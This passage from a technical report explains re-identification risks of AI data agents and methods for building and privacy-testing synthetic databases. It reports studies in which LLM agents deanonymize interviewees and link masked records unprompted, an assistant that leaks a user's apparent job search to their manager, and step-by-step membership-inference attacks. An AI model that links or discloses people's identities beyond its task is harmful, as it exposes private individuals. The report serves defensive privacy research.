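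*k*-anonymity fails on such data because each record has too many details. For the vast majority of subscribers, the dataset contained no similar record, so grouping them would have meant blurring almost everything. Netflix also could not have listed the quasi-identifiers in advance, because any rating an attacker knows helps to identify a subscriber, and attackers will know different ratings for different subscribers.

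Orders can identify people in the same way. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers and 1 in 500 of them buys a given item in a given week. An attacker who knows one item Tom bought and the week he bought it has about 20 candidates. If purchases are independent of each other, an average of 0.04 other customers would also match a second known purchase by chance, so the match is very probably Tom, whether or not his birth date has been coarsened.

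### Linkage without a specialist

These attacks used to require somebody who could design the matching program. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether an agent could do the same from plain instructions. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the Netflix data and took a few ratings from each one's record. They then changed half of those ratings by a star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agent had to find the record that the altered ratings came from. It could run code but could not search the web. Ko and colleagues repeated the test on three random samples:

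| Ratings known | Classical method, 14-day date tolerance | Classical method, 21-day date tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Ko and colleagues emphasise the gap between GPT-5's 79.2% and the 56.0% achieved by the classical method with a 14-day tolerance. The 21-day version is a fairer comparison, because the test moved some dates by more than 14 days. GPT-5 still scores 19 points higher than that version when only two ratings are known. With four or more, the classical method was already nearly as good, so the main change is that the attacker no longer needs the expertise. Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method with two ratings because it often failed to narrow several candidates down to one, and its results varied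 widely between samples.

### Identification from free text

Free text gives an agent many more clues to a person's identity than a few ratings do. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they use AI, after redacting some details. Li examined the 125 interviews with scientists in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were theses, which have one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents. When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

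Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the people in 33 of the same interviews and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly. The rate was lower when Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran agents on all 1,250 interviews. They accepted 43 matches, or 3.4%, requiring the same name to come up in at least three of four runs. Nobody has confirmed any of these identities with the participants.

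Lermen and colleagues also measured matching on a larger scale, using people whose identities they knew. They took users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. Language models summarised what each person had revealed, shortlisted similar accounts, compared the candidates and gave no answer when confidence was low. The researchers measured recall, the share of findable people whom the system identified correctly, and precision, the share of its answers that were right.

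At 90% precision, the system's recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts and still 55.2% with 89,000. An adaptation of the Netflix method reached 0.1% on the full set. In a separate test on film discussions, recall at the same precision rose from 3.1% for people whose two profiles had one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. Each extra order or note in a customer's record should similarly make the customer easier for an attacker to identify.

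These rates are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, since anyone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile is not hiding. Every person in these tests also had a match to find. In practice many masked records have no counterpart in the attacker's list, and precision then falls:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of records that have a counterpart. Of those records, the attacker matches a share *T* correctly and a share *W* to the wrong person. *F* is the share of records without a counterpart that the attacker matches anyway. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would keep about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one record in 10,000 had a counterpart. That would require *F* to be around one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 records without a counterpart, far too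 few to measure a rate that low. Their results for records with a counterpart are much better supported.

### When the working agent combines the clues

The agent repairing the shop's billing program can link records even when there is no attacker. Suppose it sees that masked customer 88 paid twice for a desk lamp on 9 May, and it searches the web for other shops with the same fault. If Ruth has complained about the charge on a public forum under her own name, the search may return her post. The agent then has her name and her masked order history in the same context, though nobody asked who she was. Its search has also sent details of her order to another company.

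Ko and colleagues tested how often agents link people during ordinary work. They built pairs of ten-row tables, one anonymous and one with identified customers, with exactly one person in both. In one scenario, the user asked whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more. Across 60 such tasks, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77%, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates rose to 92%, 48% and 85%.

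The 77% figure does not predict what would happen with a company's database, because the benign tasks were designed to need both tables, which encourages an agent to match rows, and real tables are far larger and contain many near-duplicates. The difference between the models is more informative. GPT-5 could link the rows when asked, but it usually did the analysis without linking them.

An agent that already knows whose data it has can also reveal a secret by combining tool results. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report for its user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. None of these reveals much alone, but the assistant combines them and tells the manager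 that the user may be looking for another job.

Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind and gave them to six models. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Instructions to include only what the task required helped a little. In four models that reasoned at length before answering, the best instruction lowered disclosure from 81.4% to 69.8%. Here too the rate reflects the design, because every tool result the task needed also contained part of the sensitive information. Qiao and colleagues say the rate is not an estimate of how often deployed systems make such disclosures.

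Masking names would not have protected the user from the manager, who knew whose expenses they were. Likewise, a support engineer at the shop who asks about customer 1041 has probably just spoken to Ruth, and so would know that anything the agent infers about health or marriage from the masked record is about her.

### Restricting search, columns and free text

Most of the high identification rates come from tests with detailed text about people's careers or with a list known to contain the right person. A typical row of shop data contains less identifying information. Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, chosen for their private content, and it identified one person. Wen and Li generated interviews from the public web pages of 822 real people. Agents found professors most easily, with average recall of 51%, and actors least easily, with 6%. Wen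 and Li attribute this to how distinctive each person's work is and how well the web documents it. Most of the shop's customers have no public page that lists their purchases.

**Web search.** With web search, Wen and Li's five best configurations identified 47.0–48.3% of the 822 people. Without it, three open-weight models still identified 15–28% from what they had learned in training. Removing search would probably protect a shop's customers more than it protected these 822 people, who had publicised themselves, because a model is unlikely to have learned much about an ordinary customer. Search has to be blocked by technical means. When Wen and Li only told the models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, but the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the transcripts.

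An agent investigating a double charge does not need birth dates, sexes or postcodes, and if the proxy removes those columns, the sports club's list can't be used to identify anyone. Order histories are harder to withhold because they contain the fault, but the proxy can limit the agent to the disputed orders and a few others for comparison, which leaves fewer purchases to match.

**Free text.** Removing names from text is not enough to prevent identification. Wen and Li used Presidio, the detector described earlier, to mask the names in 143 transcripts from which at least one model had identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them, usually from ordinary phrases such as a job description combined with a project and a time period. Replacing identifying details with false ones cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but several models treated the resulting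 contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name.

More thorough rewriting works better but loses information. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 real interviews that an agent had been able to identify. They tested several ways of rewriting them against three attacking models, and measured how many combinations of facts about the interviewee and the interview a reader could still recover:

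| Treatment of the 53 interviews | Still identifiable, depending on the attacker | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| A language model that removes eight fixed kinds of personal detail | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method, which uses web search to find the risky details in each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Replacing words at random, at the strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

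The shop's simplest choice is to leave out the notes column, unless the fault appears only there. If the agent needs the notes, Li and colleagues suggest running a web-searching agent on the text before releasing it, to find which details identify people. The result of this test holds only for the models used. On Wen and Li's 143 transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1%.

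Nobody has measured the combined risk for an agent working in a company's systems. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows a data agent across a database, documents, tools, memory and messages to other agents under one privacy policy. A system can therefore pass a separate test of each part and still leak data. For example, an agent could save a value from the database to memory and later send it to another agent that can search the web.

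## How is a synthetic database built for an agent to work in?

Linkage attacks work on masked data because every masked row still describes a real person. A synthetic database holds invented customers, so the sports club's membership list matches nobody in it. However, a generator fitted to real records can sometimes reproduce parts of them. The hard part is making the invented data consistent and lifelike. For example, an agent investigating a double charge needs customer, order, payment and complaint records that match.

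Builders use four main methods:

| Method | Does it need real rows? | What keeps the records consistent | Where the realism comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and fake-value libraries | No | The builder's rules | The builder's knowledge |
| Models fitted to real tables | Yes | Patterns in the real tables, plus repairs afterwards | The real tables |
| A seeded graph of entities | No | Every system takes its records from the same graph | Published statistics, experience and estimates |
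| Agents that operate simulated software | No | The software refuses invalid operations | The agent's choices and the software's rules |

### Why linked tables are harder than a single one

Suppose a program fills the shop's orders table by picking a plausible value for each cell. The customers table contains only customer 1, who joined on 2 March 2026, and customer 2, who joined in November 2025.

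| order id | customer id | ordered | delivered | quantity | unit price | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 7 | 2026-04-02 | 2026-04-05 | 1 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| 502 | 1 | 2026-02-10 | 2026-02-13 | 1 | 65.00 | 65.00 |
| 503 | 2 | 2026-04-09 | 2026-04-06 | 1 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 504 | 2 | 2026-05-01 | 2026-05-03 | 3 | 10.00 | 45.00 |

Each value looks fine by itself, but every row contains an inconsistency. Order 501 belongs to a customer who does not exist. Customer 1 placed order 502 before joining, order 503 arrived before it was placed, and the total of order 504 should be 30.00. An agent looking for a billing fault could report any of these errors, even though the data generator introduced them all.

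The customer id in the orders table is a foreign key, a column whose values must match a row in another table. Foreign keys are the easiest of these constraints to satisfy, because the program can create the customers first and then pick each order's customer id from the existing ones. Event order and business rules, such as how to calculate a total, need separate logic. The records must also agree across systems. If the shop has a support desk and a payment service, Ruth's complaint must come from an address the shop has on file and follow a charge the payment service recorded.

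Changes in the business also make a synthetic database harder to build. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe a coffee shop that starts recording milk choices on its third day. The change leaves behind a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new column that is empty for earlier sales, a memo about the menu, and reports that use the new column only from that day. A generator that writes the final state directly has to make all of these agree at once, and they say this approach breaks down as the number of tables grows.

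### Hand-written rules and fake-value libraries

The simplest method combines a library that generates fake values with rules for connecting them. Faker, a widely used library, produces names, addresses and similar values in local formats. Mimesis, a similar library, can also link one table to another by foreign key. The builder still has to write any rule that the library lacks, such as one requiring the delivery date to follow the order date.

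Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *ProfileFoundry*, show how far such rules can go. Their generator produces linked adults in this order:

1. It picks a type of household, such as a couple or a single parent with an adult child, using different weights for each country.
2. The household type sets each member's role, which limits their age, marital status, surname and address.
3. The generator fills in each person, starting with age. Age limits education (nobody has a bachelor's degree before 21), age and education affect occupation, and occupation sets the range of the salary.
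4. It connects partners, parents, children and siblings.
5. It works backwards from the finished person to a history of moves, jobs and marriages, so that the latest move leads to the current address.

Selvam and Ghosh released a collection of 100,000 synthetic people from eight countries, with 40,338 households and 709,228 life events. Many of the rules behind it are assumptions. For example, working adults in one household share an employer with probability 0.25 if their details are compatible, and the occupation weights are not calibrated against outside data. They say the collection does not faithfully model any population. It would give the shop believable customers, but someone would still have to write the rules for orders and payments.

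That work grows with the number of tables. *High-Fidelity and Complex Test Data Generation for Google SQL Code Generation Services* (2025) calls rule-based systems inflexible and manual generation impractical for large companies, which need data that covers both common and rare cases.

### Models fitted to real tables

A fitted model learns patterns from real rows, so nobody has to write the patterns down. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of generating data this way into fitting a model, sampling new rows, repairing them and evaluating the result.

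One older statistical method, the copula, treats the distribution of each column separately from the relations between columns. To generate customers' ages and yearly spending, a program could:

1. replace each real age and each real spending figure with its percentile in its column;
2. measure how closely the two percentiles rise and fall together;
3. draw new pairs of percentiles with the same degree of association;
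4. turn each new percentile back into an age or a sum of money, using the real columns.

Neural methods can learn more complicated patterns. A variational autoencoder compresses each row into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the row from them, then produces new rows from new random numbers. A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into a row, and the discriminator *D* estimates the probability that a row is real. Training searches for

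min over *G*, max over *D* of E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

where *x* is a real row and E is an average. The discriminator improves by giving real rows high probabilities and generated rows low ones. The generator improves by producing rows that the discriminator takes for real.

Tables are harder to imitate than images in some respects. Shi and colleagues point out that tables mix numbers with categories, common categories can crowd out rare ones, and only some pairs of columns are related. A model can match the overall distribution and still produce negative ages or married children, which is why the repair step is needed. Writing rules for the columns by hand is laborious, so in *From Noisy Oracles to Useful Constraints*, Afonja, Cüppers and Fritz use a language model to propose them, then verify the proposals and select from them.

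### Measuring fidelity against real data

If a real table exists, the simplest test compares it with the synthetic one column by column. For numbers, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*<sub>real</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>synthetic</sub>(*x*)|

where *F*(*x*) is the share of values no greater than *x*. If 30% of real customers but 45% of synthetic ones spend 50 or less, *D* is at least 0.15. Researchers call agreement between single columns marginal fidelity.

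A table can have perfect marginal fidelity even when its rows make no sense. If a program shuffled each column of the customers table independently, every column would keep the same values, but postcodes, birth dates and plans would belong to the wrong people. Evaluators therefore also compare correlations between pairs of columns, but this can still miss impossible rows. The Adult dataset, a standard table about people's education and income, records each person's education in two columns, one as a diploma and the other as a number, and only 16 combinations are valid. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports that some generated rows broke this rule and that none of its measures of fidelity or usefulness detected the error.

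Linked tables need further checks. *Beyond Marginals* (2026) counts orders without a customer and compares the distribution of the number of orders per customer, among other things. It combines five results, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35 × foreign keys + 0.20 × conditional patterns + 0.15 × value ranges + 0.15 × cross-table correlations + 0.15 × children per parent

One example of a conditional pattern is a difference in order sizes between premium and basic customers. A database passes with a total score of 0.70. Full marks for foreign keys, value ranges and the number of children per parent give it 0.65, so it could score zero on correlations, fail three quarters of the conditional checks and still pass. A team whose agent analyses customer behaviour should look at the separate results for each type of check.

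A classifier can test many columns together. The evaluator trains it to tell real rows from synthetic ones, then tests it on rows it has not seen. If half of those rows are real, accuracy near 50% means this classifier did no better than guessing. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which detection with a strong classifier was the most discriminating test of linked tables. The same research found that generators imitate child tables, such as orders, less well than parent tables, such as customers.

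Downstream tests measure whether the data is useful for a particular job. *Synthesis Without Training* trains a prediction model on synthetic rows and tests it on real rows it had set aside. A more relevant test for a data agent is to run the same queries on the real and synthetic databases and compare the answers, though this covers only the queries someone chose.

### Era by Eon: one graph behind 66 products

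All these comparisons need a real dataset, which Era by Eon does without. Era is a generator of fictional companies from the company Eon. Its user picks the company's industry, size and business model, the software it runs, and a seed, which is the number that determines every random choice. Era then builds an entity graph, a single record of all the people, customers and events in the company, in order of dependency:

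1. It creates the workforce, with managers, hire dates and countries. Some employees have already left, but the records they made remain.
2. It creates the customers and assigns them to salespeople, about twenty accounts each.
3. It adds contacts, sales, documents, chat messages, support tickets and recorded calls. Each record refers to people and events that already exist, so a ticket always comes from a contact of a real account in the graph.
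4. Simulators of 66 products, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack, rebuild the same graph from the seed. Each one keeps the part that its product would store, in that product's own format.

The simulators never exchange data, but their records match because they all start from the same graph. For example, a sales call appears in Gong, a call-recording product, with its transcript, and in Salesforce as an activity on the customer's record. An agent can therefore follow one customer through several systems, as it would have to in a real company.

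Reproducing a company from a seed is harder when the generator keeps changing. If all parts of the generator drew from one sequence of random numbers, a new employee attribute would use extra numbers and change every customer and ticket generated after it. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) explains that Era gives each of its 21 parts a separate sequence, so a change to the calls cannot alter the customers. A team can then repeat an old test on the same company after updating the generator.

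### Questions, answers and access in Era

Era computes the answer to each benchmark question from the generated records, so no one has to write or update it. A template for questions about the products might pair a question about which salesperson has the most revenue with the calculation that answers it.

For the company's internal databases, the process starts with a list of questions. A language model designs tables that could answer them, and ordinary code then fills the tables. The code makes sure some rows satisfy each question and adds near misses, which satisfy all conditions but one. For the question "Which premium customers paid twice for the same item?", the near misses would include a basic customer who paid twice and a premium customer who paid once, so an agent that ignored either condition would get the wrong answer.

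*SynSQL* (2026) applies the same idea to one query at a time. For a question about Formula 1, it built a database with two tables and 20 KB of data, compared with 13 tables and 21,836 KB in the original. The smaller database can be checked by eye and is a good test of whether a query is correct, but an agent working in it does not have to search for the right tables.

A computed answer can be correct even when an agent has no way to obtain it. Era therefore audits its benchmark by reading each fact back through the same interfaces that agents use. The audit caught a question that matched calls to contacts through an internal identifier. The real call system does not reveal that identifier, so an agent would have had to match email addresses instead. The audit rejects such questions before they can lower any model's score.

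Agents have read-only access, so one run cannot change the data for the next. An agent that attempts a forbidden write fails the test without doing damage. But an agent that is supposed to refund Ruth cannot practise the refund there.

Era also adds flaws deliberately, including misspelt duplicate customer records. These duplicates appear only in the customer-management system, so they would not reproduce Ruth's double charge, which also requires a second account in the billing system.

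### What Era's realism score measures

Eon's team had no real company to compare its data with, so it built two tools to check the data. A scorecard compares the data with target statistics in five areas: single fields, relations between fields, timing, the concentration of activity among customers, and text. For example, Era's target is for 78% of events to fall in local business hours. A detector checks for signs of automatic generation, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, or evenly spaced timestamps.

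Gruenbaum and colleagues then revised the generator repeatedly, each time fixing whatever scored worst. They report that across 23 generated companies, mean realism rose from 61.8 to 97.0 out of 100 and the lowest score rose from 48.6 to 92.8. The share of records the detector flagged fell from 55.2% to zero.

This is a large improvement by the makers' own standards. They chose the realism targets and tuned the generator against their own detector, so a score of 97 does not mean the data is 97% like a real company's. According to the companion paper by Gruenbaum and colleagues, the generator and the scorecard use the same table of 13 targets. Seven come from published statistics or operational experience, three describe only a general shape, and three are estimates. If the estimate for call length is wrong, the generator will produce calls of the wrong length and still receive the full score.

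The team also scores every change on a seed that it never used for tuning, where the lowest-scoring company got 91. This guards against a generator that suits only the companies used in development, but it cannot reveal a wrong target because the scorecard applies the same targets to every seed.

Many of the companies were also too small for some of the checks. In the companion paper's comparison, where the mean rose from 60.3 to 99.1, all 23 companies had scores for timing and text, but only four to seven had enough data for each of the other three areas. The mean therefore depends mostly on timestamps and text, and is a weaker measure of relations between fields, which matter more for an agent that analyses sales.

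For the internal databases, the team reversed the classifier test by training a classifier to tell the generated rows from a copy with every column shuffled independently. Here the classifier should succeed, since failure would mean the columns have no visible relation to each other. Success shows that relations exist, but they may still differ from those in a real company.

### How nine models performed

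Gruenbaum and colleagues asked nine models 33 questions about one small fictional financial-technology company, three times each. Accuracy ranged from 42.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the top score was wide, from 61.6% to 90.9%. Only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant, and all three involved GPT-5.4 Mini.

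The models averaged 92.6% on simple filtering questions, 39.6% on questions that needed data from more than one system and 3.7% on questions that required several dependent steps. No model correctly found the median time taken to resolve a support ticket. The test's limits of 25 turns, 40 tool calls and 8,000 characters per tool response may explain part of the difficulty. An agent that must read every ticket can easily reach these limits, and 106 of the 891 runs ended before the model gave an answer.

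The test used three of the 66 products, and its results are best read as a comparison between models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), another benchmark with a simulated company, describes its own results the same way and does not estimate performance on a real company's data. It warns that tasks become easier than real ones when the simulator makes the same simplifying assumptions as the systems being tested.

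### Agents that operate simulated software

The fourth method creates data much as a business does. In *Synthesis Through Simulation* (STS), a system from the software company SAP, a language-model agent carries out operations in simulated business software, which checks each one against its rules. For the shop, the agent would open an account, place an order and pay for it. If it tried to refund more than the customer had paid, the software would reject the refund and keep it out of the database. The agent does not need to know how the tables are arranged.

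*Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the synthetic data satisfied all the constraints in ten environments, with an average marginal fidelity of 0.88. Statistical generators could not run in seven of the ten because they needed real data to start from. Agents with access to the database schema failed 82% of their attempts in an airline environment, where the steps of each task depend closely on one another.

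The perfect constraint score follows from the design, because the same software creates the data and decides what is valid. The score shows that the method works as intended, but the data can be only as correct as the simulated rules. Real databases also contain records from old software and past faults that current rules would reject. This method will not create such records unless the simulation includes their causes. The 0.88 score covers single columns, so it does not measure relationships between them, such as whether large customers place large orders. Comparing it with Era's 97.0 does not show which system is more realistic, because the two scores measure different things.

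SynthCorp, a system from Google, simulates the events of a business instead of operating its software. A language model proposes types of event, such as daily sales or a change of menu, and a person reviews them. The system turns each type into a program made from twelve basic operations, places the events on a virtual calendar and runs them in order. It records every change in a log that the tested agents cannot see, and uses the log to check the answers to its questions. *TableFactory* also works from a short description, such as a butcher's shop in a Barcelona market, and simulates the business to fill twenty linked tables.

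Zhang and colleagues generated seven sets of company data with up to 1,000 operational tables. The six smaller sets passed every automatic check, and 0.2% of queries failed in the largest. The agents needed the simulated documents as much as the tables, because a memo might say, for example, that discounted staff sales do not count as revenue, which no table would show. Models that saw only the table structure failed such tasks. Retrieving one document raised overall accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and searching in several steps added another 12 to 20.

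### A staging database matched to production rates

In *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026) at Adobe used a synthetic database to test an agent that finds the right datasets for predicting customers' behaviour. The database copies the structure of the production data and matches its event rates and the sizes of its customer groups and product catalogues. This requires summary figures from production but exposes no real customer's row to the agent.

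The database covers a moving window of 26 weeks in three industries:

| Industry | People | Events | Events per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 10,000 | 17,825 | 1.8 |
| Financial services | 10,000 | 49,651 | 5.0 |
| Healthcare | 10,000 | 285,854 | 28.6 |

A generator that used one rate for everything would miss these differences, and an agent might then find behaviour equally easy to predict in all three industries. Even if the generator matches the rates, whether the right people have the right events depends on the relations that the builders added.

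The team also planted decoys. One old dataset supposedly covers six months but contains only two weeks of data, and a billing dataset uses event names that resemble those in the financial data. Some columns have plausible but misleading names. These decoys will mislead an agent that chooses data by matching words, as might happen in a company with years of neglected tables.

The database sits in a staging environment behind the same interfaces as production, so the agent needs only different credentials to move to real data. The right answer to a question about last week changes as the window moves forward, so each test includes a program that recalculates it. Tamhane and colleagues used 55 test cases to measure how well an automatic judge agreed with human experts about the agent's answers. They did not set out to test whether an agent that scores well on this database also scores well on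 Adobe's real data.

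## Can synthetic data reveal the real records behind it?

Synthetic data can reveal real records only if real records were used to make it. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *How to DP-fy Your Data* and warn that many people wrongly assume all synthetic data is private. Era's fictional companies cannot reveal what Ruth Okafor bought, because Era never reads the shop's tables. A generator fitted to those tables may repeat parts of her orders.

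A language model that writes rows without seeing the shop's tables cannot leak them, but it can leak records from its training data. In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash only the column names of Adult, the public table of education and income. About 70% of the rows the model wrote were exact copies of the table's first 25 rows.

### Membership inference

Generators seldom copy whole records, so researchers usually test whether an attacker can tell if a given person's record was used to make a dataset or model. This subtler attack is called membership inference. Suppose the shop fits a generator only to the records of customers who bought blood pressure monitors. Anyone who works out that Tom Hale's record was used learns that he bought one.

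The strongest attacks use shadow models, which are imitations of the shop's generator that the attacker trains. The attacker needs Tom's record, a large supply of similar records and the same generating program, but not the shop's tables:

1. The attacker draws many samples of similar records and adds Tom's record to half of them.
2. The attacker fits a shadow model to each sample and has it produce a synthetic table.
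3. In each synthetic table, the attacker counts the rows that match Tom on various sets of columns, such as postcode and plan, or birth year and sex.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell from these counts whether Tom was in the sample.
5. The attacker runs the classifier on the shop's synthetic table.

Researchers often measure such an attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a table made with Tom's record than to one made without it. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

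People with unusual records are the most exposed. If hundreds of customers resemble Ruth, the generator produces rows like hers whether or not it was trained on her record. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the only person in the Adult dataset whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, produced that value in 92% of synthetic tables when this person was in its training data and in none when they were not. If the person was in the training data for half the tables, an attacker who simply searched each table for the country would be right about whether they were included 96% of the time.

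### Distance to closest record

Training hundreds of shadow models is expensive, so many companies and researchers measure distance to closest record (DCR) instead. For a synthetic row *s* and the set *R* of real rows behind the generator,

DCR(*s*) = min over *r* in *R* of dist(*s*, *r*)

The distance usually combines the differences between numeric values with one point for every category that does not match. For comparison, the evaluator sets aside some real records that the generator never sees and measures their distances to *R*. The synthetic table passes if its closest rows, usually judged by the 5th percentile of distances, are no closer to *R* than the closest unseen records.

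This test catches a generator that copies whole rows. It misses the person from the Netherlands because a synthetic row containing that country can differ in every other column and so be far from the real record. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that an exact match does not prove copying, since two people may share the same values, and that finding no matches does not establish privacy.

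Releasing the distance scores can itself expose real records. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms* (Du and Li, 2025) cites attacks that used similarity scores to recover a large proportion of the unusual records in the real data.

### What the distance test missed

Yao and colleagues tested three older generators on three tables: Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a sample of the UK census. In each of the nine combinations, they attacked 100 records that looked especially exposed, using 1,000 shadow models for each record. In seven combinations, every synthetic table passed both the DCR test and a stricter one that combined three distance measures. In the worst combination, 12% of the synthetic tables failed the stricter test.

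In most combinations, the attack still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for many of the records and above 0.8 for some. It worked equally well whether or not the table had passed. For one generator on Adult, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records behind the synthetic data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, so the leak extended beyond the records they had picked out as unusual.

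Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic rows, also leaked. Yao and colleagues made 20 synthetic tables with two such models, and all 20 passed the DCR test. For most of the tables, an attacker who saw only generated data could identify more than 5% of the real members without misidentifying any of 200 non-members. With so few non-members, the true false positive rate could still be one or two percent.

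These attackers are better equipped than most outsiders, since few people have thousands of records resembling those of the shop's customers. The shop's own staff have such records and can run the attack before releasing anything. A failed distance test is still a good reason to reject a table. In *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025) used DCR to show that three generators produced rows clearly closer to the training data than unseen real records were.

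### A faster distance-based check

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, argue that shadow models are impractical for a company that refreshes its data every week. Their check measures the distance from each real record to its nearest synthetic row. It then fits one smooth curve to the distances of members, whose records trained the generator, and another to those of non-members. For a record at distance *d*,

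P(member | *d*) = *f*<sub>member</sub>(*d*) / (*f*<sub>member</sub>(*d*) + *f*<sub>non-member</sub>(*d*))

where each *f* is the height of a curve. The formula assumes that members and non-members are equally common. The company already knows who the members are, so it can check how often the formula is right.

The saving in time is large. These are the figures for CTGAN on a table of hospital records:

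| | Shadow-model attack | Distance-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 10 | 48,000 |
| Time on the same 20-core processor | 20 hours 48 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Extra preparation | None | 30 to 90 minutes on graphics processors |
| Accuracy, where guessing gives 50% | Not reported | 75.6% |

Pathak and colleagues estimate an average speed-up of about 200,000 times, assuming that the computation needed for shadow models grows in proportion to the number of records tested. A company that attacked only its few dozen most exposed records would get a much smaller speed-up.

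Across four datasets and six generators, the check's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 97.5%. A result of 97.5% is a clear reason not to release the table, but a result near 50% is much harder to interpret, because the check measures only distance and could miss the person from the Netherlands just as DCR does. Pathak and colleagues say that their method preserves the accuracy of shadow-model attacks, but they timed those attacks without reporting their accuracy. They compared accuracy only with an older distance method, so they have not answered Yao and colleagues' objection.

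Some of their evidence for hidden risk is also weak. They report that on UK census data, the check could identify at least a tenth of members while wrongly flagging one in a million non-members. But the test had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure such a rate. For one of these generators, they had also found no statistical difference between the distances of members and non-members.

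The check is still useful as a weekly screen. The shop can also run a shadow-model attack on the most exposed records whenever it changes its generator, though neither test can rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about whether one record was included, even an attack invented later. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a randomised program that produces the release. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

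Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

In words, adding or removing Tom's record can make any result at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

The limit applies directly to an attacker's belief. By Bayes' rule, seeing the release multiplies the odds that Tom was included by the probability of that release with his record, divided by its probability without it. This ratio is at most e<sup>ε</sup>. An attacker who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so the belief can rise to at most

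e<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)

For ε = 1 this is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. For ε = 2 it is 7.389 / 8.389, or about 88%.

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |

A program usually achieves this by adding random noise. One person can change a count of premium customers by at most 1, so the program adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. Many generators use a weaker definition that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, so the limits in the table can fail with a small probability.

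Differential privacy does not hide general patterns. If the synthetic data correctly shows that older customers often buy blood pressure monitors, anyone who knows that Tom is an older customer can infer that he may have bought one, even if the generator never used his record.

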